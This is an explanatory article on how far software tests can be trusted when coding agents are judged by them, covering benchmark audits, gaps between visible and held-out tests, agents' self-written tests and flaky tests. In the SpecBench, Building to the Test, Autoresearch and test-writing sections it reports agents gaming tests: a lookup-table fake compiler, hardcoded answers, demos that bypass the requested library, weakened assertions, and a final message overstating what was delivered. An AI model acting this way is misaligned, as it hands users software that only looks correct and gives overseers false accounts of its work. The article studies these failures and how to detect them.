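A separate repair, SWE-Bench Pro Verified, refined 102 tasks and stopped agents from looking up solutions online. Dan and colleagues report that, with these changes, 186 of one model's passes became failures and 15 of its failures became passes. Copied fixes are often correct code, so these reversals are better evidence of what the benchmark was measuring than of whether its tests judge code correctly.

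In *Benchmarks as Software* (2026), Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues audited Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks for agents. Its creators had reviewed and attacked the tasks before release, yet 28 of the 89 needed repair. In 57% of those, the tests and the instructions disagreed. One task was to speed up a database query, but its tests also required the database file to stay identical byte for byte, which the instructions did not mention. In 43%, a software package or website that the task relied on had changed since release, which can make a suite start rejecting correct code even though nobody has edited the tests.

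Buchanan and colleagues ran 19 agents on both versions. The ranking barely changed (a correlation of 0.958), but individual agents' scores moved by up to 12 percentage points and their positions by up to three places. Most of the change came from five tasks, on which the pass rate rose from 15% or less to over 50%. False rejects cluster in a few tasks because an unfair test tends to reject nearly every correct solution to its task, while the suites for other tasks may reject none. The two weakest agents scored slightly lower after the repairs, probably because they rarely solve hard tasks and some tests had become stricter.

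### New tests need checking too

Tests added to prevent false accepts can themselves be wrong. Rajan had a language model write tests to block the exploits found in SWE-bench Verified, then ran each test on the gold patch. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result, 65 (61.9%) rejected the gold patch. Adding those tests to the suites would have replaced false accepts with false rejects. The causes in a sample were simple mistakes: one test used the wrong import, another repeated an argument, and a third asserted the opposite of the function's documented behavior.

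Rajan also asked a model to judge whether each new test blocked its exploit. Of the 61 positive verdicts that could be checked by running the tests, 30 were wrong. Even when Rajan first discarded tests that failed on the gold patch, 16 of 42 positive verdicts were wrong (38%), in each case because the exploit also passed the test. In the run without that filter, the judge rated 7 tasks as repaired, but running the tests confirmed only 1. These rates are rough because only 8 tasks were eligible for repair, but running a test on two patches takes so little compute that there is little reason to rely on a judge instead. The later version of the pipeline, which requires each test to pass on the gold patch and fail on the wrong one, produced valid tests for 290 of 324 wrong fixes in the SWE-smith data.

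The code that runs the tests can fail too. Rajan discovered that one of the audit's own scripts applied only the parts of a patch that fit, dropped the rest, and ran the tests without reporting an error. In 2015, Qi and colleagues traced many of GenProg's supposed successes to similar faults.

Chen (2026), in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, studied a fault of this kind in τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers by changing records in a database. τ-bench doesn't test code, but its oracle also checks against a reference solution, comparing the agent's final database with the one that solution produces. To do this, the oracle resets the database and runs the reference solution in it, and the audited version didn't restore the agent's data afterward. The first verdict was correct, but Chen's own software requested a second one after the session had ended, and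 by then the oracle was comparing the reference solution's result with itself. Over 4,320 sessions, the success rate was 94.3% with the fault and 65.5% after correction. The correction lowered each agent's success rate by between 24 and 34 points and changed which agent ranked first.

Chen proposes eight checks for an oracle:

- Calling it does not change the state that it grades.
- Two calls in a row give the same verdict and leave the same state.
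- Verdicts do not depend on the order in which it scores the sessions.
- If it crashes partway, it restores the state and reports the error.
- When a session ends, the environment still holds what the agent left, with no extra actions recorded.
- An agent that did nothing, or only said the right words, fails.
- The reference solution passes.
- An acceptable alternative form of a required answer passes.

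Chen planted 21 faults in three oracles, and Chen's checks caught 54 of the 57 fault-oracle combinations that observably changed an oracle's behaviour. All three misses involved the same fault, which makes an oracle hide its own crash. Chen designed both the faults and the checks, so the detection rate for unknown faults could be much lower.

The last three checks also apply to coding tasks. An empty patch should fail, the gold patch should pass, and a correct patch written another way should also pass. Dan and colleagues confirmed the first two for all 642 of their tasks. The third is harder to automate, and it's the one that would have exposed the flaw in the Pylint tests.

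### Why the rates differ so much

Rajan's finding that 57.8% of tasks accept a wrong patch is largely unrelated to OpenAI's finding that 59.4% have serious flaws, though the percentages are similar. Rajan's figure concerns a determined attacker and 49 tasks from two projects, while OpenAI's concerns tasks that a strong model often failed. A task can belong to both groups if its tests require a particular function name but hardly check what the function does.

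The measured share of wrong submissions depends at least as much on the definition of "wrong" as on the sample. On DeepSWE, a benchmark whose creators wrote both the tasks and the tests from scratch, Yao and colleagues refuted 43.5% of passing submissions. Rajan examined 1,344 passing submissions to a slightly later version and confirmed 12 as wrong, or 0.9%. Rajan's scripts had first found 542 patches, or 40%, that differed from the gold patch on something the instructions state. Two models agreed that 47 of these were wrong, and a stricter review confirmed 12 and left 15 undecided. The two audits covered different models and submissions, so the definition may not explain the whole gap. Rajan describes 0.9% as a lower bound. Yao and colleagues' figure may be too high, since it also rests on a model's reading of what a task requires. A cheaper variant of their method refuted 64% of the same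 submissions, but the full audit had refuted only half of those.

None of the audits reports the false-accept rate that a developer needs for Bayes' rule. Yao and colleagues' counts allow an estimate. If every refuted pass is wrong, and so is every submission that failed, the false-accept rate is the number of refuted passes divided by the total of refuted passes and failures:

| Benchmark | Submissions | Passed | Refuted | Share of passes refuted | Implied false-accept rate |
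|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 1,000 | 805 | 61 | 7.6% | 24% |
| SkillsBench | 85 | 55 | 10 | 18.2% | 25% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 1,462 | 751 | 219 | 29.2% | 24% |
| DeepSWE | 6,236 | 2,848 | 1,240 | 43.5% | 27% |
| SWE-Marathon | 79 | 28 | 15 | 53.6% | 23% |

The share of passing submissions later found to be wrong varies sevenfold, but the implied false-accept rate (the share of wrong submissions that pass) is about a quarter in every case. By these figures, SWE-bench Verified's test suite is no better at catching wrong code than DeepSWE's. Passes on SWE-bench Verified are more trustworthy because a far smaller share of its submissions were wrong.

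Both assumptions are doubtful, and errors in them would shift the estimate in opposite directions. If a third of the failures on SWE-bench Pro were really correct code, its false-accept rate would be 32%. If half of the refutations were mistaken, the rate would be 13%. A developer could reasonably start from 25% and try values on either side. That starting point suits held-out tests, which these benchmarks use, but is probably too low for visible ones.

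## What do agents build when they can run the tests as they work?

Coding agents usually revise their work until the visible tests pass, so good and bad programs score about the same on those tests. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measures how much worse such programs do on held-out tests.

### Single features and combinations

In each of SpecBench's 30 tasks, an agent builds a piece of systems software from a written specification and a set of empty functions. The reference implementations range from about 1,500 lines for a parser for the JSON data format to about 110,000 lines for an operating system kernel.

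The visible tests exercise one feature at a time. For an SQL database, one test joins two tables, another groups rows, and a third filters the groups. The held-out tests combine these features, for example in a single query that joins employees to departments, groups the result by department and then filters the groups. The specification tells the agent that the software must handle such combinations, and the reference implementation passes both suites. For each program, Zhao and colleagues calculate a gap like Sion and April's, but with the share of tests passed in place of the probability of passing a whole suite:

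gap = visible pass rate − held-out pass rate

Zhao and colleagues ran Codex, Claude Code and the open-source agent OpenCode about 2,000 times. Visible pass rates were close to 100% in most settings, whichever model was used, but held-out pass rates varied widely. The largest gap between the two was 21 percentage points on tasks with fewer than 10,000 lines of reference code, and 100 points on tasks with more than 25,000 lines. The 90th percentile of the gaps, which one run in ten exceeds, rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in code size. Code size explains only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21).

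Part of this growth comes from the benchmark's design. The long tasks have on average nine times as much reference code as the short ones, but about as many visible tests (54 against 53). Zhao and colleagues point out that the number of ways features can interact grows much faster than the number of single-feature tests. The searches were also short, typically finishing within two to four hours. That is not long for writing a kernel, and a kernel could pass its 36 visible tests with many parts unfinished.

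Stronger models had smaller gaps, though even the strongest had some. Zhao and colleagues used scores on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam for language models, as a rough measure of strength. This result is less informative if every model passes nearly all the visible tests, because the gap is then roughly 100 minus the held-out pass rate, and ranking models by gap mostly ranks them by how well their software works.

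### Longer searches and fuller suites

In SpecBench, an outer search program prompts the coding agent repeatedly and selects which version of the code it works on next. Zhao and colleagues compared three strategies. Linear always continues from the latest version and delivers the last one. Autoresearch also follows a single line of versions but keeps the one with the best visible score. AIDE explores several branches and continues from the highest-scoring candidate.

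No strategy was consistently best. Claude Code's gap was between 43 and 48 points under all three. AIDE gave Codex its best held-out results but OpenCode its largest gap. Longer searches did not reliably help. The typical gap for Codex and Claude Code grew in the later steps, and the largest gaps often grew as well. An earlier study, which the paper reprints, had agents speed up code for graphics processors. The difference between success on the visible measure and success in real workloads grew from 26 points after 10 steps to 58 after 100.

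In one run on the C compiler task, the search made the result worse. Codex wrote a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. Later in the run, it compiled the visible test programs with GCC, a compiler already installed on the machine, and recorded their outputs in a 2,900-line table. Its new "compiler" looked up each input in the table and produced code that printed the stored answer. This version passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. AIDE ranks candidates by their visible scores, so it discarded the genuine compiler.

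To narrow the gap, Zhao and colleagues showed the agent some tests that combine features, while keeping the held-out suite fixed. The gap on the SQL database fell from 35 points to 9, but the gap on the C compiler rose by 25 points, and on several other tasks it barely moved. The SQL task has only 11 held-out tests, so its 26-point drop amounts to about three tests. If the visible pass rate includes the new, harder tests, the gap can also shrink because the agent fails some of them, so the held-out pass rate is a better measure of whether the extra tests improved the program.

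### A library that the tests never reach

SpecBench's agents always had visible tests, so its results don't show what the same agents would have built without them. *Building to the Test* (Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz, 2026), a study done at Microsoft, compared what agents built with and without visible tests. The agents had to take a data table written for React, a framework for building web interfaces, and rebuild it for Angular, another framework. The original code, about 5,800 lines long, served as the specification, so agents could consult it when unsure of the intended behaviour. The instructions asked for a library of reusable parts that other developers could build into their own applications, "*not* as monolithic demos".

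Ma and colleagues wrote 222 tests that operate the table in a browser and check that it behaves like the original. One checks that the sort arrow moves to whichever column the user clicks. A library does nothing until an application uses it, so the tests run on a small demo application, which the agent also writes. The agent sees each test's name and whether it passed, but not the test's source code.

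Ma and colleagues ran GitHub's Copilot CLI under three conditions, three times per condition with each of two models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, for 18 runs in all. In the first condition, the agent had no access to the tests. In the second, it could run them, but its instructions described them as "a development aid, not as the goal". In the third, the researchers removed this warning and some other guidance, and told the agent to finish when the tests passed and it had covered what the task required.

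They then audited four features of each program: row selection, sorting, column resizing and keyboard navigation. For each feature, the demo might call the library's code or contain its own version and leave the library's code unused. In some programs the library had no code for the feature.

To confirm the audit, Ma and colleagues replaced library code with code that does nothing and reran the tests. Disabling the resizing code in one of Claude's libraries reduced passing resize tests from 29 to 17, so the demo did depend on it. The same change to one of GPT's libraries left all 29 passing. They also disabled all 12 pieces of library code that the audit had classed as unused, and no test result changed. Disabling each of three pieces classed as used made tests fail.

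| Condition | Model | Tests passed in each run (of 222) | Features that bypass the library (of 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tests | Claude | 177, 165, 189 | 0, 0, 0 |
| No tests | GPT | 148, 166, 173 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Tests with a warning | Claude | 222, 222, 222 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Tests with a warning | GPT | 221, 222, 161 | 3, 3, 0 |
| Tests without the warning | Claude | 222, 222, 222 | 0, 1, 3 |
| Tests without the warning | GPT | 222, 221, 221 | 3, 4, 3 |

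The GPT run that scored 161 could have run the tests but never did. In the other 11 runs with tests available, the agent passed at least 221 tests, but in seven of them the demo bypassed the library for at least one feature. One GPT run produced a single 1,758-line file and no library, yet its final message listed "standalone table primitives" among what it had delivered.

The rise from 148–189 to about 222 overstates the improvement because the two sets of scores measure different things. The agents without tests wrote libraries but no demos, so Ma and colleagues built demos afterwards, and those scores reflect the libraries. The later scores reflect the agents' own demos. When a demo bypasses the library, its score is a poor measure of what a developer would get by installing the library. The demos Ma and colleagues added also introduced errors. They found that one supplied behaviour GPT's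 library lacked, and lowered that run's score from 170 to 148. They put the remaining errors at one to eight behaviours per run.

The agents also worked longer when they could run the tests. Claude's runs took 17 to 27 minutes without the tests and 65 to 221 minutes with them. Despite the extra time, Claude dropped some ordinary good practices. Without the tests, it always included the file needed to publish the library and 10 or 11 test files of its own. It included neither in any of the six runs with the tests, even when the demo used the library throughout.

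GPT bypassed the library in all five runs in which it used the tests, and Claude did so in two of six. If both models were equally likely to do this, a split at least this uneven would occur about 6% of the time. Claude did it only when the warning was absent, but each condition had only three runs, and the instructions also differed in other ways. Ma and colleagues present the study as evidence that the behaviour exists and leave open how common it is.

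### Inability, narrow attention or gaming

Zhao and colleagues call any positive gap reward hacking, but when they inspected the programs, they found that deliberate exploits were rare. In the most common kind of failure, an agent wrote separate code for each SQL feature, and the grouping code could not find columns that came from a join. One such database passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones. They write that this is "not the agent deliberately reward hacking".

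Ma and colleagues state that "the agent is not cheating", because their tests check real requirements and the agent can't read the source. But later in the paper they lean towards calling the behaviour a failure of integrity, because the agents' notes show them planning around the tests.

This is partly a dispute about words, since reward hacking need not be intentional. But the right response depends on the cause. If the agent can't build a working database, the developer needs a stronger model or a smaller task. If it could have built one but focused only on passing the tests, better tests or instructions may be enough. If it knowingly gamed the tests, the developer also has reason to doubt its account of the work.

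The size of a gap doesn't show which of these happened. Zhao and colleagues also tested a C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under human supervision. Its developers had never used SpecBench, so nobody could have tuned the compiler to SpecBench's visible tests. It still passed 97.8% of them and only 83.3% of the held-out ones. Nearly all the gap came from invalid programs that a compiler should reject, such as one that passes three arguments to a function that takes two. The test suite the compiler's developers had used contained only valid programs.

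Of the 299 held-out tests for the C compiler task, 61 check that the compiler rejects invalid code, which is a separate requirement rather than a combination of features. If the visible tests include no such checks, a compiler that handles every valid program but rejects nothing will have a gap of about 20 points between its visible and held-out scores.

A gap can also be small for a bad reason. Some of the C compilers that agents wrote for SpecBench had no gap because they didn't work at all. Sion and April also found no gap in any of 15 runs, but those programs were small services with precise specifications, and they were correct.

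Some loss on new data is normal even without reward hacking. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) gave agents data-prediction tasks with a planted shortcut that raises the visible score but fails on held-out data. On the task scored by accuracy, the median gap between visible and held-out scores was 25 points in runs that judges labelled as reward hacking and half a point in the rest. About 70% of the rest still did slightly worse on the held-out data. The judges had seen the held-out scores, so this difference doesn't independently confirm their labels. The design is still useful because researchers who plant the shortcut know what an exploit would look like and can search the program for it.

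#### Could the agent have done better?

Inability is a less likely explanation for an agent's failure if the same agent succeeds when its incentives or feedback change. GPT built real libraries in all three runs without tests and in the run where it ignored the tests, so it clearly knows how to organise one. But it never reached a near-perfect score with a demo that used its library throughout, so it may have been unable to do both. Claude did both in four runs, so inability is a poor explanation for the two runs in which it bypassed the library.

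*Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa et al., 2026) gives a clearer case. Agents wrote a program to identify Quran verses in speech transcripts, and it was scored on a fixed set of recordings. In each of three runs, Codex put between 19 and 41 verse identifiers directly into its code, largely as memorised answers, while Claude Code put in none. In a second study, the researchers added a held-out set, told both agents about it and stopped showing them the expected answers. Codex stopped memorising, and on the held-out recordings its program made fewer errors in finding and separating verses than Claude Code's did (0.085 against 0.121), so it had evidently been able to write a general solution. Several things changed between the two studies, so they don't show which change stopped the memorising.

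Better feedback can also reveal missing features that an agent had not noticed. The 2026 paper *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* describes an agent's version of `make`, a tool that builds software from source code. The agent's version passed all the tests the agent had written but could build little beyond a simple C program. Trying it on Linux, PostgreSQL and other real software exposed the missing features, which took about another week to implement and debug.

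If agents get better feedback and still score low on held-out cases, the more likely explanation is that they can't do the task. In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to build other agents from written requirements and two example cases per task. Programs that scored at least 90 out of 100 on the examples averaged 9.9 on held-out cases, which also covered requirements missing from the examples. Giving the coding agents more examples, prescribing a design or telling them to test their work changed the scores, but the held-out scores stayed low.

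#### Did the agent know?

An agent can leave the same gap by focusing too narrowly or by deliberately gaming the tests, and its notes may not show which happened. One GPT run set out to "implement only the behavior the harness can observe", and its library lacked three of the four features. A Claude run also looked for "the minimum implementation needed" to satisfy the tests, but it built a library that its demo used for all four features.

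A note is stronger evidence when it shows that the agent knew a shortcut was invalid and used it anyway. Prasad and colleagues tested seven agents and used a model to check the transcripts for signs that the agent was aware of the problem. For six of the agents, the model found some awareness in at least 88% of the runs that both judges had labelled as hacking.

The delivered code and the actions that produced it are even better evidence. *SWE-Marathon* (2026) describes an audit of 1,300 long runs in which a language model read each agent's actions and gave them a suspicion score from 0 to 1. Honest engineering scores about 0, a first suspicious step such as probing the grading program scores about 0.3, and a run whose submitted work deliberately bypasses the tests scores 0.85 or more. The lookup-table compiler would fall in that top range because it cannot compile anything outside its table.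 The duplicated sorting code in Ma and colleagues' demos would score below it because the code does sort the rows, although the developer had asked for it to be in the library.

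## Can an agent rely on tests it wrote itself?

The tests in the previous section came from researchers who knew what the software had to do. In everyday use an agent often has to write its own, and if it has misread a requirement, it can put the same misreading into the code and the tests. Suppose an agent remembers that century years are not leap years but overlooks the exception for years that divide by 400. It writes this:

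```python
def is_leap(year):
    return year % 4 == 0 and year % 100 != 0

def test_is_leap():
    assert is_leap(2023) == False
    assert is_leap(2024) == True
    assert is_leap(1900) == False
    assert is_leap(2000) == False
```

The function and the last assertion are both wrong, because 2000 was a leap year. All the tests still pass, and the suite looks thorough because it includes two century years, executes every statement, and fails if someone deletes either half of the condition. If a developer later adds the missing exception to the function, the last assertion will fail, and an agent told to make the tests pass may remove the exception.

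Tests an agent wrote itself can catch slips, like a mistyped operator, but they have almost no chance of catching the agent's misreading of the task. Suppose an agent writes 100 programs, of which 60 are correct, 20 contain slips and 20 are based on misreadings. Its tests pass 57 of the correct programs, 2 with slips and all 20 based on misreadings, so 72% of the passing programs are correct. If the tests caught misreadings as well as they catch slips, 93% would be correct.

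### Programs that fail together

When an agent tests its own code, the expected output in the test is a second answer to the same question, so a pass shows only that the two answers agree. Engineers faced a similar problem with N-version programming, long before language models wrote code. In this method, several teams write the same program separately, the system runs every version on each input, and the majority answer wins. Some engineers also proposed treating agreement between two versions as a test oracle. The method's reliability calculations assume that the versions fail independently.

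*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. The program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version first had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran every version on a million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests.

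Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, including two on which eight failed. If their failures had been independent, we would expect about 126 such inputs.

About half of the faults involved more than one program. For instance, the programs had to determine whether three points lie on a straight line. Several programmers checked whether the angle at one of the points was zero and forgot that the angle is 180 degrees when that point lies between the other two. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification for such faults. They suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder than others and lead different people to the same mistake. They also warned that their result came from a single application.

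Different coding agents make some of the same mistakes when given the same task. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave a program specification from 1986 to 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language. Of the 48 programs that passed all 200 acceptance tests, 27 had no failures on a million inputs. Two or more of the other 21 failed on the same input in 429 cases, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

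The main cause was a mistake in geometry. The program has to decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius, and many versions calculated the circle that passes through all three. When the points are nearly in a straight line, that circle is very large, even though a much smaller one would contain them. The mistake appeared in all three programming languages and in programs from several agents.

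Letting three programs vote still helped, cutting the average number of failures from 387 to 131. However, more than half of the failures by single programs came from one version that failed 10,469 times. Voting removes such failures because the other two programs outvote the bad one, but it can't help on an input where two of the three make the same mistake.

Using different models reduces the overlap somewhat. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had twelve models solve 224 programming-contest problems, then let groups of three or five programs vote. The groups achieved about 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, and less than 30% when one model wrote every program in the group. The calculation treats all tests of a problem as equally hard, so some of the shortfall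 may come from hard inputs rather than from similar reasoning, though developers lose the benefit in either case.

These experiments compared programs with each other, so they don't directly measure how often code and tests share an error. But an agent's code and tests usually come from the same model, which was the least independent arrangement Nogueira and colleagues tried.

### Tests written with the code in view

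Another problem for an agent that writes its tests last is that its own code is already in the prompt. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) measured the effect of this in *On the risk of coding before testing*. They had five models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, solve short Python tasks from three benchmarks. For each task, they kept the faulty program that failed the fewest reference tests, so the faults were fairly hard to find.

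They then asked for tests in two ways. One conversation contained the task and the faulty program, presented as the model's own earlier answer. The other was new and contained only the task. A suite counted as detecting the fault if one of its tests failed on the faulty program and passed on the correct one. Suites written with the faulty program in the conversation detected about 14% of the faults, and suites written from the task alone detected 25%. The task-only suites detected more faults for every model.

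Seeing the code seems to make a model neglect the task description. In a related comparison, models that saw both the description and the code did only 1.9 percentage points better than models that saw the code alone. Asking them to reason step by step or to check their tests did not close the gap with models that saw only the description. With the checking step, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 7,789 tests instead of 4,374 and still found fewer faults than it did from the description alone.

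The difference probably comes from the expected outputs, with tests written after the code triggering the bug but asserting the wrong answer. Coverage doesn't explain it, since both kinds of suite executed about 97% of the code. The choice of inputs doesn't explain it either, since suites written from the task alone detected more faults even though they often had fewer inputs on which the faulty and correct programs behaved differently.

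*Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026) found the same effect in real Java projects. One of its examples is a method that should report whether two pieces of text have the same contents. The faulty version returns `false` when one is a `String` and the other is a `StringBuilder`, even if both contain "abc". A model given this code wrote a test requiring the method to return `false`.

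Researchers asked eleven models from 2025 to write tests for 318 methods with known bugs, then ran each test on both the buggy version and the developers' fixed version. A test confirms the bug if it passes on the buggy version and fails on the fixed one, and finds the bug if it does the reverse.

| What the model saw | Tests that confirm the bug | Tests that find the bug |
|---|---|---|
| Buggy code | 3.84% | 2.98% |
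| Buggy code and a description that the model wrote from it | 3.80% | 3.17% |
| Only that description | 2.69% | 4.50% |
| Fixed code | 0.46% | 8.51% |

The percentages are small because most tests never exercise the bug. Among the tests that distinguish the two versions, about 57% of those written from buggy code pass on the buggy version and fail on the fixed one, compared with 5% of those written from fixed code. A developer can't achieve the last row in practice, because the fixed code gives away the right answer. The third row is achievable, and it suggests that the code has to be removed from the prompt entirely, since adding a description beside it changed very little. A later section covers giving the test writing to a separate tester in a fresh context.

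Using a more capable model may not make self-written tests safer to rely on. Models that reason before answering wrote more bug-confirming tests from buggy code than other models did (4.6% against 2.9%), but also more bug-finding tests from fixed code. Zhao and colleagues infer that models that understand code well are also more easily misled by it.

### What agents put in their tests

Those experiments controlled what the model could see, whereas agents in the public projects that Banik and colleagues examined chose what to test. The share of new test files with a strong oracle ranged from 18% to 67% depending on the agent. The task also mattered. Across new and edited files, 25.6% of the test changes in bug fixes had a strong oracle, compared with 18.2% of those in new features, where a project is less likely to have tests already.

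A strong test oracle can still be wrong. For example, `assert is_leap(2000) == False` counts as strong because it compares a result with an exact value, but 2000 was a leap year. A weak test might miss a misreading of the leap-year rule, but this assertion enforces the misreading by failing correct code. Test changes that combined several kinds of strong check had 28% higher odds of acceptance by a project's maintainers, after adjustment for the agent, the size of the change and other factors, but it is unknown whether those checks expected the right answers.

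By the usual measures, newer agents write better test suites than people do. *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests?* (Pasternak, Langley et al., 2026) removed the human-written tests from 240 open-source projects in Python, C++ and Rust and had three agents write new ones. It also renamed identifiers and cut off network access to make it harder for the agents to reproduce the original tests.

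| Author of the tests | Mutation score, all projects | Lines covered | Tests that pass even when the code does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 5 | 0.82 | 93% | 13.5% |
| Cursor with Grok 4.6 | 0.78 | 91% | 12.3% |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 | 0.72 | 87% | 8.1% |
| Human developers | 0.63 | 76% | 10.7% |

The agents' lead shrank as projects grew. On projects of 5,000 to 10,000 lines, Codex did about as well as the human developers, and only Claude Code stayed far ahead. Claude Code and Cursor also relied on writing many tests, covering 2.2 and 3.7 lines per test, compared with 8.5 for the human suites.

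These scores don't show that the agents' tests would find bugs already in the code, because mutation testing starts from the existing program. The faulty suite at the start of this section would score well, since its tests fail after most changes to the faulty function.

Pasternak and colleagues also read the records of 675 Codex runs. In 11.1% of them, the final suite contained a bad oracle. In some of these runs, the agent had weakened an assertion until it no longer checked what it was meant to check. In others, the agent had recognised a behaviour as a mistake but written a test that preserved it anyway. Such a test can be used for regression testing, but it is misleading as evidence that the program is correct.

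### Whether the tests improve the result

Faulty tests can still help an agent choose among programs. CodeT, a method that Microsoft researchers published in 2022, had a model write many candidate programs and, separately, many tests from the task description. It grouped the programs that passed exactly the same tests, then scored each group by multiplying the number of programs in it by the number of tests they passed. On the HumanEval exercises, choosing from the highest-scoring group raised the success rate of OpenAI's code-davinci-002 from 47.0% to 65.8%.

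The score rises with agreement, so it works when correct programs agree with one another and wrong ones fail in different ways. Suppose a model writes 20 versions of `is_leap` and ten tests. Seven tests concern ordinary years and three concern 1900, two of which correctly expect `False`. If 12 programs follow the full rule and 8 check only for divisibility by 4, the correct group scores 12 × 9 = 108 and the faulty group scores 8 × 8 = 64. If the group sizes are reversed, the faulty group wins by 96 to 72, so a common misreading can outscore a correct solution even when most of the tests for 1900 are right.

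An agent working on a single program uses tests differently, and the benefit there is harder to detect. In *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (2026), Chen, Peng and colleagues analysed runs by six models on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5.2 solved 71.8% of the tasks and created new test files on 2.4%, while Kimi K2 Thinking solved 63.4% and created them on 97.6%. These models differ in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of testing.

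Chen and colleagues therefore changed the instructions for four of the models and reran the same tasks, telling two models to write new test files and the other two not to.

| Model | Instruction | Change in tasks solved (of 500) | Change in input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write tests | 0 | +9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Write tests | −5 | −4% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Do not write tests | −13 | −49% |
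| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Do not write tests | −9 | −33% |

None of the changes in tasks solved is statistically significant. But Kimi's result is compatible with a loss of up to 6.4 percentage points, so the experiment doesn't show that the new tests were useless. The agents could also still run the project's existing tests or try out code on the command line. The results suggest that extra test files add little when an agent has other ways to check its work, and that they take considerable resources for some models.

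The content of the files may help explain this. On tasks it solved, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote about 5 assertions and 20 statements that print a value. The other models that regularly wrote tests also wrote more print statements than assertions. Printed values show an agent what the code does, and an odd value may prompt it to look again. But the agent still has to judge the output using the same understanding of the task that it used to write the code.

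### Mistakes that later work builds on

A mistake that passes the agent's own tests does more harm when later work depends on it. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) studied this with 280 chains of 20 requests, taken from the histories of 140 Python projects. Each request started a new conversation on the code left by the previous one. Hidden tests graded every submission, but the agent never learned the results, and the next request came whether or not the submission had passed.

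Ten models completed an average of 95% of requests when they took them one at a time, but only 51% of the 20-request chains. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, completing 67% of the chains. Most of the drop is what you'd expect from errors accumulating over 20 requests. If each request succeeded independently 95% of the time, 36% of chains would finish without an error, and 39% actually did. In another 12% of chains, agents made errors but fixed them in time, which counts as completing the chain because only the final code has to pass.

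Better evidence that mistakes spread comes from giving agents the same request on different starting code. When their own earlier code had passed the hidden tests, agents did nearly as well on it as on the developers' code, with an average difference of one percentage point. When it contained an undetected mistake, they failed 9 to 19 percentage points more often than on the developers' code. The extra failures therefore came from undetected mistakes, and the agents' own tests barely reduced the chance of making one. Only 14% to 33% of the hidden tests that failed passed again later in the chain.

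Asking a model to review the work did not solve the problem. Cuadron and Gupta gave each of the ten models 2,180 finished implementations, half of them wrong, and asked whether to accept each one. The models averaged 53% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Seven of the models accepted between 77% and 95% of the wrong implementations. The other three, all from OpenAI, were stricter but rejected between 41% and 58% of the correct ones.

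The hidden tests decided which implementations were wrong, and a model had written the specifications from those tests. If a specification left out something the tests checked, a reviewer could not have known about it, so 53% may understate how well the models review. Cuadron and Gupta reduced this risk by having three families of models compare every specification with its tests, but no person has reviewed all the specifications.

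A little outside information helped. After each failed request, the agent got one message saying that verification had failed and one chance to repair the code. Chain completion rose from 51% to 59%, and individual models gained 1 to 22 points. After a successful repair, the next request failed no more often than it did on code that had been right from the start. Starting again without the message did not help.

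The agent still had to guess what was wrong, and its repairs sometimes broke other things. The share of chains in which a previously passing test failed at some point rose by 3 to 9 points. For the two models that received repeated rejections, GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3, naming the failing tests once worked about as well as three rounds of the bare message. An imperfect outside check could still help. When Cuadron and Gupta deliberately rejected one correct submission in ten, completion fell by at most 2 points, but rejecting every other one removed most of the gain.

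## What if the test result is random or forged?

Cuadron and Gupta deliberately rejected some correct submissions. Ordinary test suites also reject correct code unintentionally, because many contain flaky tests, which can pass and fail on the same code. The agent can therefore receive a wrong result even when all the inputs and expected outputs are right. A broken test script or an attacker who controls what the agent sees can have the same effect. Rerunning a test helps with flakiness but does little about a broken script or an attacker.

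### Why tests flake

Many programs do several things at once, and a test can fail because those things finish in an unexpected order. *An Empirical Analysis of Flaky Tests* (Luo, Hariri and colleagues, 2014) examined 201 changes that developers had made to fix flaky tests in 51 open-source projects, and identified the cause in 161. In 74 of these, the test started some work and did not wait properly for the result. One test for the database HBase started a server, waited two seconds and checked that the server was online, so it failed whenever the server took longer than that. The developers fixed it by making the test wait until the server responded.

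Other timing conflicts between parts of a program that run in parallel caused 32 of the 161, and the order in which the tests ran caused 19. Suppose users can switch `is_leap` to the older Julian calendar, in which 1900 is a leap year. If one test makes that switch and never undoes it, a correct test for 1900 will pass only if it runs before that one. The remaining causes included unreleased resources (11), the network (10), the system clock (5) and random numbers (4).

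The mix of causes of flaky tests depends on the language. Test order accounts for 59% of flaky tests in Python projects, according to a study by Gruber and colleagues cited in *Flaky Test Sanitisation via On-the-Fly Assumption Inference for Tests with Network Dependencies* (2022). Of 53 fixed flaky tests in Rust projects, *A Preliminary Study of Fixed Flaky Tests in Rust Projects on GitHub* (2025) attributes 34% to asynchronous waits (waiting for work that runs in the background), 25% to concurrency, 9% to the network and 6% to randomness.

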